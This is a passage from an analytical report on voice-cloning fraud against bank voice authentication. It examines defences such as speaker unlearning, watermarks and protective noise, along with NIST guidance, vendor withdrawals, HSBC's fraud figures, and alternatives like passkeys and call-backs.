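Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested a filter of this kind. It replaced the user's sample with another person's whenever the sample's similarity score with a forbidden speaker exceeded 0.86. With only one forbidden speaker, the filter worked so poorly that clones of permitted speakers resembled their samples no more than clones of the forbidden speaker did. The threshold was a default setting on a verifier that gives high scores to many pairs of different speakers, so a commercial filter may do much better. But a filter outside the model is useless if people can download the model and run it on its own.

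Speaker unlearning changes the model itself so that it no longer reproduces particular voices. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) introduced the approach for Voicebox. Lertpetchpun and colleagues adapted it to another generator, StyleTTS2, and developed a stronger version. If $G$ is the original model and $\hat{G}$ the modified one, the aim is

$$\hat{G}(x,s_f)\approx G(x,s_r),\qquad \hat{G}(x,s_r)\approx G(x,s_r)$$

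Here $x$ is the text, $s_f$ is a forbidden voice and $s_r$ is a permitted one. In about half of the training examples, the researchers supplied a forbidden speaker's recording but kept a permitted speaker's voice as the target, so the model learned to produce somebody else's voice when given a forbidden one. The stronger version also penalised output that stayed close to a forbidden voice.

The table gives results for the stronger version on voices from the model's training data. Similarity compares the output with the sample, and the last column gives the share of words in permitted voices that speech recognition software got wrong.

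| Forbidden voices | Similarity, forbidden | Similarity, permitted | Word errors, permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.87 | 2.7–2.9% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 2.9% |
| 15 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 3.7% |

With one forbidden voice, the method worked well and barely affected copies of other voices. With 100, copies of the forbidden voices were only slightly less similar to their samples than copies of the permitted voices, which had also become less accurate. The 2025 method did not separate the two groups at that scale, with scores of 0.78 and 0.79. Lertpetchpun and colleagues suggest that the voices lie close together in the model's internal space, so pushing the output away from one forbidden speaker can push it towards another.

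Voices absent from the training data were somewhat easier to suppress. This is encouraging because most bank customers' voices would not be in that data. But the study covered only one model and one verifier, used no human listeners, and did not test whether someone could restore a suppressed voice. Requests to remove voices would also keep arriving, a problem that another group of researchers began to study in 2026. The method already performs poorly with 100 people, and a bank would need to protect far more.

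### A mark in the sound

An inaudible watermark does not prevent cloning, but it lets software recognise the speech afterwards. AudioSeal, which researchers at Meta published in 2024, uses two neural networks trained together. The first takes a recording $\mathbf{x}$ and computes a faint waveform of the same length, which software adds to the original:

$$\mathbf{x}_w=\mathbf{x}+\delta(\mathbf{x})$$

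The second network estimates the probability that each sample of the result carries the mark. Training penalises the first network for marks that listeners would notice, and penalises both networks when the second misses a mark or detects one that isn't there. Loud sounds mask quiet ones nearby, so the mark can be stronger where the speech is louder. During training, the researchers also removed the mark from random stretches and distorted the audio with noise, filtering and compression, so that the second network learned to recognise what remained of the mark.

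Reading the mark sample by sample shows where the synthetic speech is. If someone replaces only the last word of a genuine two-second recording of "The parcel arrives on Tuesday", the second network produces 32,000 probabilities, one per sample, which should be low for the first four words and high for "Tuesday". AudioSeal can also hide a 16-bit message in the mark. The 65,536 possible messages are enough to identify the model or version that produced the speech.

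A watermark detector finds only the marks it has been trained to recognise, as the watermark test in *From One Stolen Utterance* showed. It cannot distinguish generated audio with no mark, or with an unfamiliar one, from a recording of a person, so failing to find a mark does not show that the speaker is human. Banks would need a common watermark standard or a separate detector for each company's mark.

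Banks would also need permission to use the watermark readers. Hassan asked ElevenLabs whether the public could detect any watermark it used, and whether the police got more information than the public did. Keeping a reader private has some value, because people trying to erase a watermark can't use it to check whether they succeeded, but it also stops banks from using it.

The cryptographically signed metadata that ElevenLabs said it was adding is less useful over the telephone, because the signature is attached to the audio file and an ordinary call transmits only the sound. A watermark can be carried in the sound itself, but it has to survive the loss of high frequencies and the compression that also make detectors less reliable.

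### Noise added before publication

People can try to protect their own recordings without a cloning company's help. *SafeSpeech* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes software that adds faint noise to speech before the speaker uploads it. Small changes to a waveform can greatly alter what a neural network computes from it, even when a listener hears almost no difference. The software designs the noise using a surrogate speech model, since the model a thief might use is unknown. A model trained on the protected recording should then imitate the voice poorly.

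SafeSpeech also shapes the noise over time and frequency to make it less noticeable. Zhang and colleagues report that it protected voices better than earlier methods, worked against models other than the surrogate, and withstood attackers who adapted to it. It was also fast enough to use in real time.

Those results apply to the models and attacks available at the time of testing. *De-AntiFake* (2025) evaluated protective noise against people who try to undo it, and found that existing techniques could neutralise a considerable part of the protection. The remaining noise still made the clones somewhat worse, but a stronger technique in the same paper weakened the protection further.

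No study gives a lifespan for this kind of protection, but thieves gain an advantage over time because they can save a recording and wait for a better cloning program. The speaker cannot update copies that other people have saved. The noise also doesn't protect podcasts, voicemail greetings and school videos already published without it, so protecting a new recording probably makes little difference for a customer whose voice is on dozens of old ones.

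### Models that nobody can recall

Several of these measures assume that a company runs the model on its own computers. Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, note that people commonly run open-source speech libraries locally. The developer of an open model can publish a new version with a consent check, a watermark or fewer voices, but anyone who has already downloaded the old version can keep using it unchanged.

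Withholding a model does not stop others from rebuilding it, as the unofficial version of a Microsoft model in *From One Stolen Utterance* shows. Restrictions on commercial services still deter people who lack the skill or patience to run a model themselves. An account with one of these services can also help the police trace a fraudster, although a determined thief can avoid both the restrictions and the tracing.

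### Giving people their voices back

The main argument against banning voice cloning altogether is that it can help people who have lost their speech. Lifespan, a non-profit US health system, was one of OpenAI's partners for Voice Engine. Its doctors used the model to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a vascular brain tumour, using audio from a video she had recorded for a school project. Other partners used the model to translate videos in the speaker's own voice and to give people who cannot speak a less robotic voice.

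That patient would have had trouble with most of the safeguards described here. Someone who can't speak fluently can't read out a consent statement, and if the school video had contained effective protective noise, her doctors could not have used it. A service could accept confirmation from a doctor or relative instead, but would then have to check that confirmation as carefully as it checks voices. People with a degenerative illness can record both their voice and their consent while they still speak clearly.

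### What a bank could infer from a call

Even if each measure worked perfectly wherever someone applied it, most of them would tell a bank nothing about a particular call.

| Measure | Who must cooperate | What a bank could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Consent check | The cloning service | Any clone from that service had the speaker's permission, but the bank can't tell where a voice came from |
| No-go list or unlearning | The service or model developer, with recordings of the protected person | That service or model did not imitate this customer, but another might have |
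| Protective noise | The speaker and everyone who publishes their voice | Nobody cloned the customer from a protected recording, but an unprotected one would do |
| Watermark | The developer, and whoever controls the reader | A marked voice is synthetic; an unmarked one may be human or come from another generator |

Consent to cloning a voice also does not cover using the clone to authorise payments. An actor who licenses their voice for audiobooks, for example, has not agreed to let anyone use it at their bank.

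Only the watermark provides evidence within the call itself, and only when the reader finds one. Let $\pi$ be the share of calls that use clones and $c$ the share of those clones that carry a readable mark. If the reader makes no mistakes and genuine callers' voices carry no marks, then

$$P(\text{clone}\mid\text{no mark})=\frac{\pi(1-c)}{1-\pi c}$$

Suppose again that 1,000 of 750,000 calls use clones, and that 600 of the clones carry a mark. The reader catches all 600. The other 749,400 calls include 400 clones, so the risk that an unmarked call is a clone falls from one in 750 to about one in 1,870. But thieves who know about the mark would choose a generator that doesn't add one. As $c$ approaches zero, the risk returns to one in 750, and the bank learns nothing from a missing mark.

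A mark does not prove fraud either. Calls from a customer who speaks through a restored voice might always carry one, and so might calls from software that a customer has authorised to phone the bank. Banks should respond to a mark by asking for another proof of identity, because hanging up on every marked voice would shut out some of the people who benefit most from cloning.

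## How institutions and standards have responded

In July 2025, NIST published SP 800-63B-4, its authentication guideline for US federal agencies. Section 3.2.3 states that biometric comparison based on voice "SHALL NOT be used".

### Why NIST limits biometrics

NIST restricts every kind of biometric, partly because false match rates don't account for active impersonation and partly because other people can obtain an image of someone's face or a recording of their voice without consent. NIST also notes that a biometric comparison is probabilistic, whereas a password or a cryptographic key either matches or doesn't. A service can cancel a stolen password and issue a new one. Similar schemes exist for stored biometrics, but NIST notes that few are available, and cancelling the stored record would not stop someone who has a recording of the voice. Central databases of biometrics also create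 privacy problems.

NIST allows a biometric only alongside a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key that holds a secret. A copied fingerprint is therefore little use to a thief without the device. Centrelink's telephone check would break this rule even if NIST allowed voice, because callers provide only their voice and a customer number.

NIST lists its ban on voice among the rules on presentation attacks and gives no separate reason for it. A telephone voice check would probably have difficulty meeting the neighbouring rules even without the ban. Under those rules, a biometric system should accept fewer than 7% of impostor attacks in testing. Hong and colleagues' verifier, set to NIST's limit for accidental matches, accepted at least 43% of clones, although their experiment was not a formal test under NIST's rules.

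When a central server makes the voice comparison, as in telephone banking, the service must first authenticate the microphone or the device that contains it. A bank can do this for its own app but not for an ordinary call, which may come from any handset or computer.

Limits on failed attempts also protect a voice less than they protect a code. NIST caps consecutive wrong entries at 100, and the chance of guessing a random six-digit code within that limit is about

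$$\frac{100}{1{,}000{,}000}=0.01\%$$

Biometric authentication is capped at 50 failed attempts, or 100 if the system detects presentation attacks, with delays after the first five or ten. But a good clone may pass on the first attempt, so the cap would not stop it.

The guideline covers people who log in to US government information systems over a network, except national security systems. Other organisations may adopt it, but it does not bind Australian agencies or private banks in any country.

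### Suppliers leave while banks stay

Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched Amazon Connect Voice ID, a voice check for call centres, in 2021. AWS stopped accepting new customers for the service in May 2025, and its *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* gives 20 May 2026 as the end of support, after which existing customers would also lose access.

AWS told customers that it had decided "after careful consideration" to end support for voice biometrics. The withdrawal is poor evidence that Amazon had lost confidence in voice checks, because it recommended that customers move to Pindrop, which sells them. Customers could transfer their enrolled voiceprints, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*. Simon Marchand, a fraud and biometrics consultant, attributed the withdrawal to Amazon's lack of expertise and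 investment.

Mitchell (2025) reported in *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* that Google left more quietly, removing all references to its Speaker ID product from its website in July 2025. Matt Smallman, a consultant whom Mitchell interviewed, thought both companies had sold cheap products without the fraud watchlists and synthetic-speech detection that large banks need. As synthetic speech became harder to detect, the risk to the companies' reputations grew, which made it easier to leave. By this account, cloning, a small market and weak products all contributed to the withdrawals.

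Smallman expected Microsoft to fade from the market too. In 2022 Microsoft had bought Nuance, which supplied Centrelink and the ATO, and with it 80–90% of the market. A year after his forecast, Microsoft announced voice checks built into its own call-centre software. Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026) gave the general release date as 15 September. A Microsoft notice dated one day later scheduled a public preview for 31 August, so it is unclear how finished the product was that autumn. Companies can combine the voice check with one-time passwords and security questions, but the passwords are optional.

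The remaining specialists advertise their defences against fakes. Biometric Update reported that Veridas's software blocked every attack in a level 1 laboratory test of presentation attacks. Such a test does not cover injection attacks.

Banks and public agencies have been less inclined to abandon voice authentication. Services Australia updated its instructions for creating a voiceprint on 9 November 2026, and the ATO published its privacy notice in January. HSBC's *Voice ID* page for customers in the Isle of Man was still online in July, as were the Lloyds Bank and Ulster Bank pages of the same name. Chase's *Security as unique as your voice* was online in June.

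| Service | What callers can skip if their voice passes |
|---|---|
| Services Australia (Centrelink) | PIN and security questions |
| ATO | A series of questions on every call |
| HSBC, Isle of Man | Two digits from a telephone security number |
| Lloyds Bank | Security number, password or questions |
| Ulster Bank | Password |
| Chase | Additional security questions |

HSBC's web page still describes Voice ID as "a new technology" and its launch in branches as yet to come, so parts of the text are probably years old and the page is weak evidence of what the bank does today. The UK Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5929733*, an early 2026 decision on a customer's complaint, is firmer evidence about the same banking group. In it, the ombudsman describes Voice ID as part of fraud prevention at first direct, an HSBC brand.

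Some institutions have adopted voice checks since the journalists' 2023 tests. Bank of Ireland announced in 2024 that it would add them as part of an investment of more than €34 million in its telephone and customer systems, according to Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*. Metro Credit Union in Massachusetts, which has nearly 200,000 members, chose a voice check in 2025. PLANADVISER, a trade publication on retirement plans, lists TIAA, Transamerica, Fidelity, Schwab and Empower among the companies that verify identities with voice-based tools.

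No major bank appears to have announced that it was dropping voice checks because of cloning. Political pressure has had little visible effect. In May 2023 Senator Sherrod Brown, then chair of the Senate Banking Committee, asked six US institutions what they were doing about cloned voices, according to Biometric Update's *6 US banks buttonholed on voice biometrics*. Two of them, Chase and Charles Schwab, had voice authentication pages online three years later. Schwab's page, *Schwab voice ID Service*, offers access with the phrase "At Schwab, my voice is my password."

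Banks may have changed more than their websites suggest. A bank can keep the name Voice ID but limit what customers can do by voice alone, for example letting them check a balance but not move money. Vanguard, a US investment company, still lists voice verification among its security features but also requires temporary codes. Banks in Italy were explaining their precautions against cloned voices by October 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Voice cloning e banche* (2026).

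American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports a spring 2025 survey of 125 executives at banks, credit unions and payment companies. A third said they had experienced deepfake attacks and adjusted their processes, while 20% had no formal plan. The survey covered deepfakes generally, so it doesn't show how many of these companies changed their voice checks.

Companies' assurances to customers are harder to defend. HSBC tells Isle of Man customers that thieves "can't replicate your voice". Fidelity says that a voiceprint "cannot be duplicated or used elsewhere". That may be true of the stored voiceprint, which works only with Fidelity's system, but a thief needs a recording of the customer rather than the voiceprint. The UK ombudsman accepted a similar claim, that a voice "cannot be guessed or imitated like a password or PIN", about three years after a journalist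 first used a cloned voice to pass a British bank's voice check.

### Has AI "fully defeated" the voiceprint?

In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Federal Reserve conference in Washington that it was terrifying, and "a crazy thing", that financial institutions still accepted voiceprints as authentication. "AI has fully defeated that," Altman said, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says financial industry faces a massive ‘fraud crisis’* (2025). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, replied that the two might be able to work together on new verification methods.

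Altman gave no figures, but there is a good case for the claim. Free programs can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech, and clones have passed research verifiers, a bank's app and several banks' telephone lines. A customer whose voice has been cloned cannot change it. A bank doesn't know which customers have recordings online, so it has to assume any of them might.

"Fully" is an overstatement, since the same checks have refused many clones. But a check can be unsafe on its own without failing every time. In Wang and colleagues' study, the bank app accepted clones from the weaker of two programs on roughly one try in three, and no bank would keep a PIN system that let a prepared thief in that often.

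Defenders of voice checks mostly concede that a clone can pass. "We've known for a long time that voice ID is spoofable," Jim Mortensen of the research firm Datos Insights told American Banker. Mortensen suggests combining the voice with a PIN or a security question, a deepfake detector, and signals such as how the customer types or swipes. Adam Gill of Stearns Bank also prefers adding layers to abandoning biometrics. A thief who has cloned a customer's voice would still need the customer's PIN or phone.

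They also argue that the usual alternative is worse. James Lee of the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US non-profit, said in KQED's *Why does my bank want my voice to login* that Social Security numbers, driver's licence numbers and addresses are "all readily available". According to Mitchell, fraudsters who pose as bank staff are a far greater threat to passwords and security questions than to biometrics.

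Which side is right depends on how many impostors bring a clone. Suppose that 40% of impostors can answer a bank's security questions, and that its voice check accepts 1% of strangers and 70% of clones. If a share $a$ of impostors use clones, the share who pass the voice check is

$$0.70a+0.01(1-a)$$

| Impostors who use a clone | Pass the voice check | Pass the questions | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
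| None | 1% | 40% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 14.8% | 40% | 5.9% |
| All | 70% | 40% | 28% |

With these invented figures, the voice check does better than the questions until about 57% of impostors use clones. A bank's past records may well come from a time when almost none did, but relying on voice alone gives thieves a reason to start cloning.

In every row, requiring both a voice match and correct answers is better than requiring either alone. The last column assumes that having a clone and knowing the answers are unrelated, which is optimistic because a thief who has studied a customer closely is more likely to have both. A bigger problem for defenders of voice authentication is that the services listed earlier use it to spare callers another proof of identity. The argument for using voice as one signal among several is sound, but it supports only services that check the other signals before allowing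 anything important.

### HSBC's £249 million

In May 2021, HSBC UK announced that its voice authentication system, Voice ID, had kept almost £249 million of customers' money from telephone fraudsters over the previous year (HSBC UK, 2021). More than 2.8 million active customers used the system. Since its launch, it had identified over 43,000 fraudulent calls and protected more than £981 million.

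HSBC calculated these figures itself and did not publish its method. Dividing £981 million by 43,000 calls gives about £22,800 a call, which seems a lot for a typical thief to request by telephone. The bank may have counted the whole balance of each account that a fraudster tried to enter. If so, £249 million is the amount exposed, and Voice ID prevented less than that in losses.

The announcement gives no baseline either. To work out how much fraud Voice ID prevented, HSBC would have to estimate how many of those callers would otherwise have got past the security questions and any later checks on payments. The total also leaves out impostors the system accepted, because the bank could count only the calls it recognised as fraudulent.

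HSBC UK also reported a 50% fall over the year, but described it in different places as a fall in telephone banking fraud, in attempted fraud and in reported fraud. Fewer attempts might mean that thieves had moved to other channels or had given up. The sums of money seem to have fallen much less, though the comparison is rough because the periods overlap. HSBC UK (2020) had credited Voice ID with stopping £208 million of attempted fraud between January and mid-October 2020, or about £22 million a month. The later figure works out at about £21 million a month.

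Both announcements also predate the cloning programs that matter now. Research systems could already imitate a stranger from a few seconds of speech, but VALL-E appeared in 2023, the year a reporter used a free online service to get into a Lloyds account. HSBC's announcement describes fraudsters who steal or guess personal information and adds that "they can't replicate someone's voice". Its figures are therefore reasonable evidence that a voice check stops many impostors who speak in their own voices, but almost no evidence of how well it stops clones.

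Part of the benefit came from HSBC comparing new calls with a library of known fraudsters' voiceprints. Cloning would weaken this defence too, because a fraudster using a customer's cloned voice should no longer match recordings of the fraudster's own earlier calls.

### What the alternatives prove

A passkey is a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The private key is on the customer's device and the bank holds the public one, as Mobile ID World's *JPMorgan Chase Enhances Mobile Banking Security with Anti-Deepfake Measures and Passkeys* explains. At each login the bank sends a fresh random number $r$. The customer unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device uses the private key $k$ to compute a signature $s$. The bank then checks the signature with the public key $K$:

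$$s=\text{Sign}_k(r),\qquad \text{Verify}_K(r,s)=\text{valid or invalid}$$

Nobody can feasibly compute a valid signature without the private key, and an old signature is useless because the next random number will be different. Recordings of the customer's voice, however many, therefore do not help a thief pass the check.

The device also ties the passkey to the bank's web address, so it will not produce a valid login for a site that imitates the bank's. NIST calls this phishing resistance. A code that the customer types in or reads aloud is not phishing-resistant, because an impostor who obtains it can pass it to the real bank. Some passkeys can synchronise across devices, which is convenient, but the customer must then protect the account that synchronises them.

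Chase has begun to use passkeys for signing in and resetting passwords, and is working separately on defences against fake voices on incoming calls, according to American Banker's *Chase adds login step to fight Face ID spoofing, AI deepfakes*. A successful passkey login proves that somebody unlocked a device holding the customer's key, but not that the customer understands what is happening.

App confirmation provides similar proof during a telephone call. The bank sends a request to the customer's app while the caller waits, and the customer unlocks the phone and approves it. The approval shows that someone with access to the phone agreed to the request, but that person may not be the caller. The app should therefore show exactly what the customer is approving and warn them to refuse if they did not call the bank.

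Neither method would have protected Fideuram, since the chairman was genuine and could have confirmed the order in any app. A call-back is more useful against that kind of deception. The person who receives a request hangs up and dials a number already on file, so it doesn't matter what number the first caller displayed. Andrew Witt, a fraud manager quoted in Charles Schwab's *AI Voice Cloning*, gives the public much the same advice.

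A call-back to a known number proves only that somebody answered it, so the check fails if a thief controls that number or has the phone. It also fails if the number comes from the suspicious message or from an email sent to support that message.

Requiring a second approver helps only if the two people judge the payment separately. Suppose a fraudster can deceive any one employee 20% of the time. Two independent checks would let through 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the attempts. If the second employee trusts the first, the rate stays at 20%. At Fideuram the finance director sent the money on the chairman's instructions, so two people took part but probably only one assessed the story. Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026) reports that the money vanished within a few hours. A compulsory delay on unusual transfers would have left more time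 for someone to call Messina or Nastasi.

Chase lets individual customers name a trusted contact who receives alerts about high-risk wire transfers but cannot see balances or use the account. The contact does not approve the payment, so this protection depends on how quickly they read the alert and reach the customer.

Devices and telephone networks can supply evidence of identity without any effort from the caller. According to FF News' *Santander makes telephone banking more convenient than ever*, Santander announced plans to let callers prove their identity with their voice and the number they were calling from, instead of keying in personal ID or security numbers. But a displayed number is easy to fake, and the CISPA researchers did so in their experiment with relatives and friends.

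Telephone companies could confirm which device or SIM card a call comes from. Mitchell quotes Smallman as calling their failure to share such data with businesses "the real missed opportunity". Sharing it would make it much harder to pass off a computer as the customer's phone, though it would not show who was holding the phone. Stearns Bank also treats a change of device as a sign of risk. Customers often buy new phones, so such a change is a better reason to ask for more proof than to refuse the caller.

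### When the customer loses the phone

Most of these methods depend on a device or number that customers sometimes lose. A bank then has to let them back in without their usual proof, and account recovery can become the easiest way into the account. If the bank registers a new passkey for anyone whose voice passes a check, an attacker whose voice clone passes can register their own passkey without having to break the cryptography.

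NIST requires services to give users a way to cancel a lost or stolen authenticator as soon as they report it. Its separate rules for account recovery include notification. A bank could reasonably go further by limiting transfers for a few days after a reset and sending the notification to the customer's old contact details as well as the new ones.

At HSBC in the Isle of Man, a customer who doesn't know their telephone security number can answer additional questions and then set up Voice ID, so the new voiceprint is only as trustworthy as the answers. A customer who fails the questions has to visit a branch with photo ID. This is slow, and hard for people who live far away or are housebound, but it is more secure because a cloned voice doesn't help an impostor pass an in-person check.

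### Customers whom the usual methods exclude

NIST requires services that use the biometrics it permits to offer every user a non-biometric alternative. Some people need one because they cannot produce consistent speech. HSBC asks customers with a speech impediment for at least three strong recordings of its phrase, and suggests they may find the security number easier.

The bank advises against Voice ID for people who use a voice box or speech synthesiser, partly because some machines use the same voice. Two customers with the same machine could match each other's voiceprints. A synthetic voice made from someone's own old recordings would avoid that problem, but a synthetic-speech detector might flag it on every call.

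Institutions have different rules on voice authentication for carers. HSBC lets people set up Voice ID on an account they have permission to operate, for example under a power of attorney. In its *Voice ID FAQs*, AIB tells carers in Ireland that they can enrol only on their own accounts, and Services Australia does not let a nominee record a voiceprint on a customer's behalf.

It is harder to judge from outside a bank how well its voice system handles accents. Mr N, the customer in the case against first direct, said that the bank's system struggled with regional accents. The ombudsman found no evidence of this and thought that poor reception might explain the failed check. Staff had also offered him questions and a transfer to a colleague, but he didn't answer the questions and ended the call before the transfer. The ombudsman relied partly on confidential information from first direct and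 cited no rejection rates by accent. NIST requires the biometrics it permits to meet its false match limit in every demographic group, and recommends that they reject fewer than 5% of genuine attempts. Banks could publish false match and false rejection rates by accent.

Requiring everyone to use an app excludes some customers. In New Zealand, a man complained on his wife's behalf that compulsory app-based authentication discriminated against older customers. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme rejected the complaint because the bank had a legitimate security reason and offered alternatives by telephone and in branches (*Bank’s authentication change did not discriminate against older customers*, 2025).

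The alternative of asking customers verification questions over the phone can also fail people. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Verification questions breached no duty or obligation to customer* (2026) concerns Georgia, an older customer who called her bank about her statements and could not pass its questions. She found the employee hard to understand and the first question unreasonably difficult. She lost access to online banking and said the call had made her feel like a scammer.

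A thief can also claim to have no smartphone, so asking such callers a few personal questions is not enough. A bank could give customers without smartphones a small device that generates codes or a printed list of single-use codes, both of which NIST's guideline covers. Both work with a landline, and a recording of the customer's voice does not reveal the next code. A fraudster might still persuade the customer to read out a code, so large payments would need a call-back or a delay. Callers who cannot speak could enter the code on the telephone keypad.
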